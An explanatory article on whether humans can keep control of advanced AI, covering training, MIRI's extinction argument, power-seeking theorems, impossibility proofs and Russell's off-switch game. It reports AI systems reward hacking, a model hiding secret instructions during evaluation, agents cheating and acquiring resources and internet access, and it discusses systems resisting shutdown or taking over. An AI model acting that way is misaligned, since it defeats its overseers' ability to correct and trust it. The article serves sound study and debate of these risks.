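# Can gradual deployment and alignment research keep advanced AI under human control?

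## What human control of advanced AI means, and who disagrees about it

Human control of advanced AI is the lasting ability of people to understand, correct, restrict and shut down AI systems, and to decide what to hand over to them. An engineer who can roll back a faulty model has this control, as does a hospital that can take diagnosis away from a program and give it back to its doctors. For decades, mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists studied the subject, since no machine was capable enough to make it pressing. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when companies began to sell systems that write software, run long tasks on their own and beat specialists in some fields. Nearly everyone who writes about the problem agrees that such systems need human oversight. They disagree about whether oversight can keep working once the systems outperform the people overseeing them,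 and about how much time people have to make sure it does.

### The terms

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It could happen suddenly, for example if a system copied itself onto computers its developer does not own, where the copies would keep running after the developer switched off its own servers. It could also happen gradually. Suppose a tax authority lets an AI system assess returns, then hear appeals, then draft the rules. Fifteen years later, nobody on the staff can do the work, and no minister would dare to use the off switch, though it still functions. Each step seemed sensible at the time, which is why the definition of control includes the word "lasting".

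Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. If a shop asks an AI assistant to raise its customer-satisfaction score, and the assistant sends the survey only to customers who seemed happy, the assistant is misaligned. Alignment is different from control, since a developer can keep a misaligned system confined to an isolated computer, and an aligned one could in theory run with no off switch. But the surer people are of a system's aims, the less they need to rely on an off switch, and anyone who doubts that aims can be checked will want the switch to work.

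Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A single AGI system could do the jobs of an accountant, a translator and a programmer. Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including legal argument, military planning and chemistry research. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

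Gradual deployment means building and using AI in steps, and studying each step before taking the next. For example, a bank might let a model draft replies to customers for a year, review its mistakes, and only then let it issue refunds. Staged release applies this approach to access, giving a finished model to a few users first and to more as tests allow. Developers also vary access by user. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, released one underlying model under two names on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, went only to organisations that had passed a verification programme or bought a particular security product. Such restrictions apply to outside customers. A laboratory's own staff use a model before any customer does, so a release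 schedule cannot protect against what happens in that period.

### How developers make current models

Much of the later argument depends on the fact that today's AI systems acquire their aims through training, rather than from programmers who write those aims into the code. A rough understanding of how a laboratory makes a model helps explain why.

A large language model is a network of numbers called parameters, usually many billions of them. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each token from the ones before. The network assigns a probability, p, to the token that came next, and its error on that token is −log p. If it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the error is about 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. After each batch of text,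 an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the average error. Over trillions of tokens, the network comes to encode grammar, facts, styles of reasoning and the ways different people talk and behave, because all of that helps prediction. The resulting model is very good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant.

Reinforcement learning comes later and does much to turn a model that continues text into one that carries out tasks. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Some scores come from people who compare answers, or from a second model trained to imitate their judgments. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. These checks take little effort and are hard to dispute, and they have shaped what models are good at. *METR's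 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new line of research.

A language model has no line of code that sets its aims, unlike an ordinary route planner, where an engineer can read and change the line that makes it minimise travel time. Developers write long documents about the character they want a model to have, but these documents shape its aims only through the training examples and scores developers build from them, or as text given to the model when it runs.

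A model can earn a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. If a coding task is scored by the number of tests passed, for example, a model can earn full marks by fixing the bug or by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If nobody notices the second method, training strengthens it. High scores also don't show what a model is aiming for. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims at high scores will act alike as long as helping earns high scores, so a developer who looks only at behaviour in training cannot tell which one it has made. Researchers can read some, but far from all, of what goes on inside a network. Pessimists take this as a reason to think that no developer knows what it is building. The laboratories answer that training also lets them correct what they find, if they find it in time.

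### Two questions, and where people stand on them

Two disputes about human control of advanced AI are easily confused. The first is whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves, both in principle and with existing methods. Several of the best-known figures think it is possible in principle but not with existing methods. The second is how soon such systems will arrive. The two questions are partly independent, since someone who thinks control is impossible can still think superintelligence is a century away. In practice, though, they have to be considered together, because a safety method that needs thirty years of research won't help if the systems that need it are five years away.

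Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expect every known method of control to fail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that a working method can exist. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the subject to a wide audience. The leading laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whose views are furthest from Yudkowsky's, regard AI as a "normal technology", powerful like electricity and slow to spread for the same reasons.

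| Who | Can control hold? | How much time is there? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Perhaps in principle, after far more research; not with present methods | Nobody can name the date, so the world should halt development now |
| Yampolskiy | No: he holds that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely | Little; the only safe course is not to build it |
| Russell | Yes, for machines of a different design; not for those now on sale | Unknown, but the present course ends in loss of control |
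| Tegmark | Yes, where a proof backs it; not with present methods | Little; no superintelligence until the proofs exist |
| Bostrom | Possibly; the odds improve with careful work at the end | Possibly little, and long delay also costs lives |
| Leading laboratories | Yes, if each system teaches them enough to manage the next | Years, on their own public statements |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, largely by familiar means such as audits, limits on access and human sign-off | Decades |

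The table simplifies considerably, especially in the laboratories' row, because opinion inside those companies varies and has changed over time. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace.

Russell, Bostrom and Tegmark, whom writers often group as optimists, are optimistic only under certain conditions. Russell thinks people can keep control if developers build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Tegmark thinks people can keep control if nobody builds superintelligence until there is mathematical proof that it is safe. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence can be worth the risk if developers pause briefly to make the system safe after building it but before fully deploying it. None of these conditions holds today, and both Russell and Tegmark now warn that the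 industry's current course leads to loss of control. Their views on whether present methods are good enough are closer to Yudkowsky's than to those of the laboratories.

### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely quoted measure of capability. It records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model fails half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had to add much longer tasks, for which it has estimates of how long people would need. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*,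 cites figures from the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. These figures are second-hand and the trend may not continue, but they are strong evidence that progress has not stalled.

The same update found that models were much weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports; models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told reporters that this did not surprise him. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping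 with much shorter stretches of real work than benchmarks suggest. He says that from June to October, the length of internal research task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He had little data from Anthropic, which has not published the equivalent. METR's own results on judgement suggest he is right that the headline figure overstates what models can do in an ordinary job. It is less clear how much that matters for control, since some relevant tasks, such as breaking into a computer, have a very clear measure of success.

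GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, is the usual reference point for the state of the art. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests: 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In mathematics it set a record of 170. In software engineering it trailed Fable 5.1 by three points. It is already no longer OpenAI's newest model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and beat it by 5.2 percentage points on a test of multi-step professional work, at under a third of the cost, according to OpenAI results in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An outside ranking on 206 specialist tasks, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also puts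 the new model first, while calling it bad at software engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagship models within ten days of each other that month, which gives some idea of how short the steps in "gradual" deployment have become. (AI may itself be shortening them: METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve at nearly twice their earlier pace, mostly because of AI's help, with wide uncertainty, as Infobae reports.)

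On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model, had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a lesser result. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Much of what mathematicians would like to know about the spread of the prime numbers depends on whether this is true.

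He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which every step of an argument is explicit enough for a small program, the kernel, to check. Software could check a text of that length in a day, which no person could, but the checker might accept a false step, or the theorem in the code might not be the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, tested for both problems. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several checkers with separate code, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They worked from an inert export so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*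 (2026) reports that two further tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and found that they matched. On 21 November the two communities' organisations certified both the statement and the proof.

For the question of control, how people came to trust the result is at least as interesting as the theorem. Alpöge had pointed the project at a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. A supervisor who could not follow the work could still establish that it was right, because the goal was stated exactly and a simple program could check every step. Most things people want from AI, such as running a company well or doing nothing its developers would object to, have neither an exact statement nor a program that can check each step.

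Some checks were still running after the proof was certified. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) ("The Riemann Hypothesis") cites a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, in which all 175,187 modules of the library had compiled without error by 22 November, while a repeat pass of Lean's standard kernel over the full export and an end-to-end check were unfinished. The completed independent checks had found no fault. In December, The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still described verification as something to come, which was fair for the slower verification by people. No journal had published a complete account that a mathematician could read, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, answered "Not yet" when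 asked in effect whether he understood the proof, but he told the Associated Press on the day of the announcement that because it had passed the computer check, it would very likely satisfy him too.

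## The case that control fails once systems are capable enough

People could trust the Riemann proof without following it because a small program checked every line. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers have no such check for an AI system's aims, and that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes losing control as the default outcome in their account. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares limits the prediction to systems that developers build with "anything remotely like the current techniques".

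MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a free and fairly complete version of the argument. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon, and wants a worldwide halt. The argument has four steps, and its conclusion depends on all of them. It claims that training shapes what a system does but does not determine its aims, that capable systems pursue their aims persistently, that survival and resources are useful for almost any aim, and that a superintelligence would win a conflict with people.

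### Aims that training leaves open

High scores in training don't reveal a model's aims. MIRI goes further and predicts, by analogy with evolution, that the aims will differ from what developers intended. Natural selection favoured one thing in our ancestors, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on. But people evolved to want other things, such as sugar and fat. That taste led to good nutrition when food was scarce, and it leads to junk food now that factories supply plenty of both. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and his colleagues expect a trained network to acquire similar proxies, which are aims that went along with high scores in training but diverge from the developer's intentions once the system has options it lacked there.

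Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced this effect on a small scale. They trained an agent to fetch a coin in a simple video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand end. It could still get through the level, but it had not learned to go for the coin. The failure became rarer when the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

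MIRI doubts that testing can show whether more capable systems are safe. A system that can tell it is not yet able to overpower its developers has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are. Bensinger compares such tests to letting a candidate for high office rule in a board game, while examiners watch, to judge whether they would abuse real power. He cites a January 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model given secret instructions during training hid them during evaluation and reasoned, clumsily, about when to lie. Penalising suspicious reasoning might only teach a system to conceal it. MIRI also does not think a developer could remove the dangerous part, since a system would seek power using the same machinery it uses to do difficult work.

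*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book leans on the comparison with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute. The comparison omits that developers can examine the systems they are training and change the training environment to correct a wrong aim, as the coin experiment shows. Natural selection did neither when it produced animals with a taste for sugar. It is credible that training can instil the wrong aims, and there are real examples, but neither evolution nor the coin experiment justifies a probability near 90%.

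### From persistence to resisting the off switch

Long tasks run into problems nobody planned for, so a system that completes them has to notice obstacles, work around them and keep going. MIRI thinks having a goal means nothing more than behaving this way, and doesn't require feelings. Its example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which keeps looking for a way to win whatever its opponent does. Companies train for the same persistence because they want software that can work for days without supervision.

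People can be obstacles to an AI system's goals. A system working towards some outcome will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or retrains it to work towards something else. That gives it a reason to avoid both, even without an instinct for self-preservation. MIRI distrusts any plan to correct an AI system's aims bit by bit because a capable enough system would likewise try to keep the aims it already had.

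But Stockfish also shows a gap in this step. It never gives up on a game, yet it does nothing to stop a user from closing the window, because it plans only over positions on the board. A persistent system resists being shut down only if its plans take in its own operation and the people who could end it. MIRI expects that to happen as companies hand over work in the wider world, where a system's plans would have to account for the off switch. That seems likely for a system that runs a business or a research programme over months, but less obvious for one that does a week's work to order and then stops.

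### Why most aims would make power useful

The general idea is instrumental convergence: some intermediate aims help with so many final aims that very different agents would all pursue them. Someone saving to open a bakery and someone saving to start a political party want different things, but both want money. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would seek resources and self-protection for this reason, and Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had imagined a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis that turned the planet into computers to work on it. (Claude's work on the hypothesis in 2026 took no such turn, which is poor evidence either way, since nobody thinks that version of Claude could have done it.)

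Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell suspected that people who worry about losing control of AI are reading human drives into machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents without human drives would still tend to seek power. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical worlds with a finite set of states, a choice of actions in each state, and fixed probabilities for which state comes next. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time, with reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

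A small example illustrates the result. An agent can go left to state A, where it is switched off permanently, or right to a junction, from which it can settle permanently in B or C. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so that only its final state matters. Any three different rewards can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, each representing a different goal. The largest reward falls on A in two of these and on B or C in the other four, so going right is optimal for four of the six goals. If the junction led to 99 final states instead of two, avoiding A would be optimal for 99% of goals. The calculation assumes no drive to survive. Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals because the agent is switched off in only one of the possible final states.

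Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to reach goals from it:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose where it started, and the factor in front stops the sum from growing without limit as γ nears 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

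The general theorem applies when one set of options contains a copy of another, so that swapping some labels turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Swapping those labels also turns each goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. "Most" here means that, among all rearrangements of any reward function over the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. It follows that, for agents that maximise average reward, most goals make it optimal to avoid ending up in any particular state they cannot leave, and designers usually represent shutdown as such a state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. When they keep the game's rules but discard its scoring, most reward functions still favour not letting the ghosts kill the player immediately.

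How far this result applies to real systems depends on its assumptions. Counting rearrangements gives each one equal weight, but developers choose rewards deliberately. In the small world above, the agent always switches itself off if the developer gives A the largest reward. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that good ones may be hard to find. The result also assumes optimal agents, and trained systems are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the result to policies that fall slightly short of optimal. This extension doesn't settle whether a trained network maximises any reward function at all.

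The theorem also covers less than the paper's title suggests. Keeping one's own options open is different from taking options away from other people, and the authors say they do not yet formally understand when the first leads to the second. The same mathematics suggests that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would close off options. In some environments, gaining power is not the best way to achieve most goals. The theorem gives good support to the claim that a system will probably avoid being switched off if it optimises well and its aims were set without regard to the off switch. It does not address whether training will produce such aims.

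### Why MIRI expects people to lose

MIRI argues that a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. People depend on air, sunlight, water and land, and nearly any large project could use the same matter and energy, so a system indifferent to people would harm them much as builders harm the crabgrass on a construction site. People could also build a rival system with other aims, which gives the first system a reason to get rid of people.

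*The Problem* describes an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In a week they would get through about two hundred years of thinking. Bensinger concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. But he expects the AI to rely on many simulations and few tests, as designers of space probes do, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run their experiments quickly. It could prepare several attacks at once and would need only one to succeed.

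The essay does not derive the ten-thousandfold figure. It notes only that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and switching speed does not determine how fast a whole system thinks. The argument does not need the figure, because a system well ahead of every human expert in computer security, persuasion and biology would be a very dangerous opponent even if it thought at human speed, provided its overseers had already connected it to what it needed.

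Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might do better by keeping people around, because under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law stops protecting the weaker side once the stronger gains more by replacing it than by trading. People replaced horses with cars, for example. The reply is sound, but it shows only that trade would not save people from a system otherwise willing to discard them.

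MIRI also doubts, based on how people have behaved, that anyone will fix the problem in time. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence and wrote that its existing methods would not scale that far. It disbanded the team ten months later after a wave of resignations. Yudkowsky had given up on the industry even earlier. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

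### Yampolskiy's claim and the halting problem

Yudkowsky and Soares think people might learn to align a superintelligence after generations of research, but Roman Yampolskiy thinks no amount of research will be enough. He says, in a line that appears in the show notes to Shapira's *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, that "the best we can hope for is safer AI", never completely safe AI, and that anything less than complete safety is not enough when the whole species is at stake.

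Yampolskiy's claim about control depends heavily on the word "indefinitely". If the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is about 37%, and for five thousand years it is below 1%. Any constant risk, however small, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. But if the chance is 1% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 98%. Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore requires that risk can't keep falling, and the fact that no system is perfectly safe does not establish that.

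The best-known attempt to prove mathematically that control is impossible is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca and colleagues, published in a journal in 2021. They assume the best case, in which someone has written, as exact code, perfectly reliable rules for preventing harm, and ask whether people could then guarantee that a superintelligence stays contained. Their answer rests on the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

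Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Then a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D then runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is right in every case.

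Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose that there is a program, Harm, that can examine any program and any description of the world it will act on, and always determine correctly whether the program would harm people.
2. Take any ordinary program T and any input I. Write a new program with two instructions: run T on I, sealed off so that this step affects nobody; then harm people.
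3. The new program reaches its second instruction only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and never does if T runs for ever.
4. Use Harm to examine the new program, without running it. The result reveals whether T stops on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

A guard that let through every harmless program and stopped every harmful one would need Harm, so it cannot exist either. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a procedure that must work for every possible program, and safety engineers do not need one. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's theorem allows an algorithm to settle the halting problem for some inputs. For example, a program that adds up a list of fifty numbers stops after fifty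 additions. Similarly, an engineer can confirm that a traffic-light controller with twelve possible states never shows green in both directions by checking all twelve, which takes a minute.

Developers can choose to write programs whose safety can be proved, and a cautious guard can run only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. The guard will refuse some harmless programs that nobody has managed to prove safe, but it will never admit a harmful one. Turing's theorem does not rule out such a guard. The theorem applies to word processors and autopilots just as it does to superintelligence, and people fly in aircraft that depend on software. The obstacles to proving a present-day AI model safe are more practical, since nobody designed its billions of parameters with a proof in mind and nobody has an exact definition of harm.

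### Whether counting possible goals proves anything

The claim about wrong aims has drawn more technical criticism than any of MIRI's other three steps, much of it about a type of reasoning called a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny fraction of the goals a superintelligence could have are compatible with human survival.

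The main attack came from Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticised a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. According to the argument they attacked, training is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest system, because a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, whereas an honest system's goals have to be benign. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. Suppose that a network has learned to sort photographs into ten categories and is then given a thousand new ones. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, all consistent with perfect marks in training, and only one is entirely right, so by counting we would expect the network to produce nonsense. Yet trained networks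 label most new photographs correctly, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts their parameters, strongly favours some of the solutions that fit the training data over others. Counting the possible solutions doesn't show which ones it favours.

The two authors have also argued that developers can access a network in ways that nobody can access another person's mind. They can read every parameter, change any of them, run the same network a thousand times on slightly different inputs, and restore an earlier copy if the result is bad. Neither evolution nor a parent has these tools.

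One answer to the photograph example is that it relies on hindsight. Networks generalise well today because researchers spent decades finding designs and training methods that make them do so, and no one has yet done the equivalent work for aims. *The Problem* also argues that training will produce wrong aims because it finds simple solutions that score well enough, then builds later ones on top. That argument doesn't require training to pick aims at random. Bensinger and his colleagues agree that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but still expect it to settle on proxies. They do count goals later, when they compare the possible aims of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose. Belrose and Pope's objection applies there, because the number of losing tickets doesn't matter if training is biased towards aims that resemble what people intended.

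Pessimists answer that developers can inspect a system's parameters without understanding them. They quote June 2024 remarks by two specialists, Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Gao thought it "quite accurate" that researchers don't understand how neural networks work. Nanda, who led a team studying this, called it absurd to go from "making progress" to thinking the danger would not be an issue. The methods have improved since then, but researchers still cannot determine a network's aims from its parameters.

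Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible bad goals is not evidence of how often training will produce one. Their example of networks that correctly label new photographs is weaker evidence that training will rarely do so, because those photographs resemble the training data, whereas the fear about superintelligence concerns situations that training never contained. Langosco's agent handled new levels well but still headed for the wrong place. Researchers will have to find out by experiment how often that happens and whether developers notice.

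### The book after a year

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, written for the book's first anniversary on 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that the danger had come nearer over the past year. They cited programming agents that automate hours of work, Anthropic's discovery by March that one of its models could hack at the level of a nation state, and swarms of OpenAI agents that got loose over the summer and coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. The OpenAI case bears most directly on their argument, because the agents pursued resources and access that were useful for their tasks, as instrumental convergence predicts. It is weaker evidence that training produces lasting aims hostile to people, since an agent that cheats for a high score may have no aim beyond that score.

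Readers who share much of MIRI's concern have disputed its account of how such systems would lead to extinction. When MIRI posted its essay *The Problem* in August 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, commenters debated at length its claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One commenter replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essays and code, and true of Go only with some careful selection. The history of chess supports the objection, since programs played it for some forty years before one beat the world champion in 1997. A defender of the essay admitted that the passage was hyperbolic and suggested a milder claim, that people usually can no longer compete within a handful of years of AI becoming competitive.

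The critic thought that this changed a good deal. If systems about as good as human experts exist for several years before vastly better ones, the earlier systems will already be at work, including on safety, when the better ones arrive. He estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. The defender asked whether this would change the conclusion, since MIRI would want a halt either way. Another participant thought people who plan to use the window are too sure of what it will look like. A further reply was that there is only one try at controlling the first system that could take over, however slowly systems improve. The critics were partly objecting that the risk was not being described honestly. Someone who expects an invasion of the United States but doesn't know on which coast should not tell people that it will come from the east, even if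 the advice to build a bigger army is the same.

One of the pessimists in the thread wrote that current AI systems want to kill people, then clarified that the systems' values are probably alien and would leave no room for humans if pursued to the limit. That is a forecast about systems far stronger than today's. The systems of late 2026 are expert at some work and poor at tasks that need judgement, so they look more like the start of the critics' intermediate period. Because laboratories replace their flagship models every few months, it is hard to say whether that period will last three years.

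## Russell's case for machines that are uncertain about what people want

The theorem of Turner and his colleagues concerns systems whose designers chose goals without considering the off switch. Stuart Russell agrees with MIRI that a capable machine with a fixed goal will resist correction, but he proposes building machines with a different kind of goal, one that gives them a reason to leave people in control of the switch.

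### The trouble with fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People specify an objective, and the machine works out which actions are most likely to achieve it. This works well in chess, where the rules define exactly what counts as a win. But in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world. He compares them to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A machine told to stop climate change might remove the people who cause it.

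Russell thinks that giving a capable machine the wrong objective is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the machine would resist having its objective corrected. This could happen even if no machine ever becomes conscious or invents goals of its own. He sees a small version of the problem in social media, where algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks can get more clicks by making users more predictable than by serving the tastes they already have.

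Russell's alternative rests on three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which he repeats in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. First, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. Second, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Third, whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests and inaction as well as choices.

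A machine that is uncertain about what people want but can't learn more will act as if it had a fixed goal. Suppose it is planning a garden and thinks the owner is equally likely to want vegetables or roses. If it can never find out which, it will choose the planting that does best on average and pursue that. If the owner is nearby and may object, the machine has reason to ask first and to stop when the owner shouts. Russell's proposal therefore depends on the machine still having something to learn from people while it is running.

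### The assistance game

An assistance game expresses this idea mathematically. In the simplest version, one person and one machine act in the same environment and share a reward, R(s, h, r; θ), where s is the state of the world, h is the person's action, r is the machine's action, and θ represents what the person wants. Both try to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each value θ might take, called a prior, and updates those probabilities as it observes the person's actions.

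Researchers first called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It is inverse because the machine works back from the person's behaviour to the reward behind it, and cooperative because the person knows the machine is watching and can teach it. For example, someone who wants a robot to lay the table might slowly set one place as a demonstration, which they would have little reason to do if they were laying the table alone.

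### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, reduces the question of shutdown to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action would be worth to a person. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the person either allow it or press the off switch.

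Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, so it does not disable its off switch.

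But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. This is better than acting without deferring, which is worth 2, only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% confident that the action is good, e must be below 0.05.

| | Robot 60% confident | Robot 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
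| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to someone who errs with probability e | 6 − 10e | 9.5 − 10e |
| Robot defers while e is below | 0.4 | 0.05 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours the action defers only while the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who judges perfectly, however confident the robot is. The advantage of deferring to such a person over the next best option is the smaller of the average harm the person prevents by stopping bad actions and the average benefit the person secures by allowing good ones. In the example these are 4 and 6, so the advantage is 4. It falls to 0.5 when the robot is 95% confident and to zero when the robot is certain.

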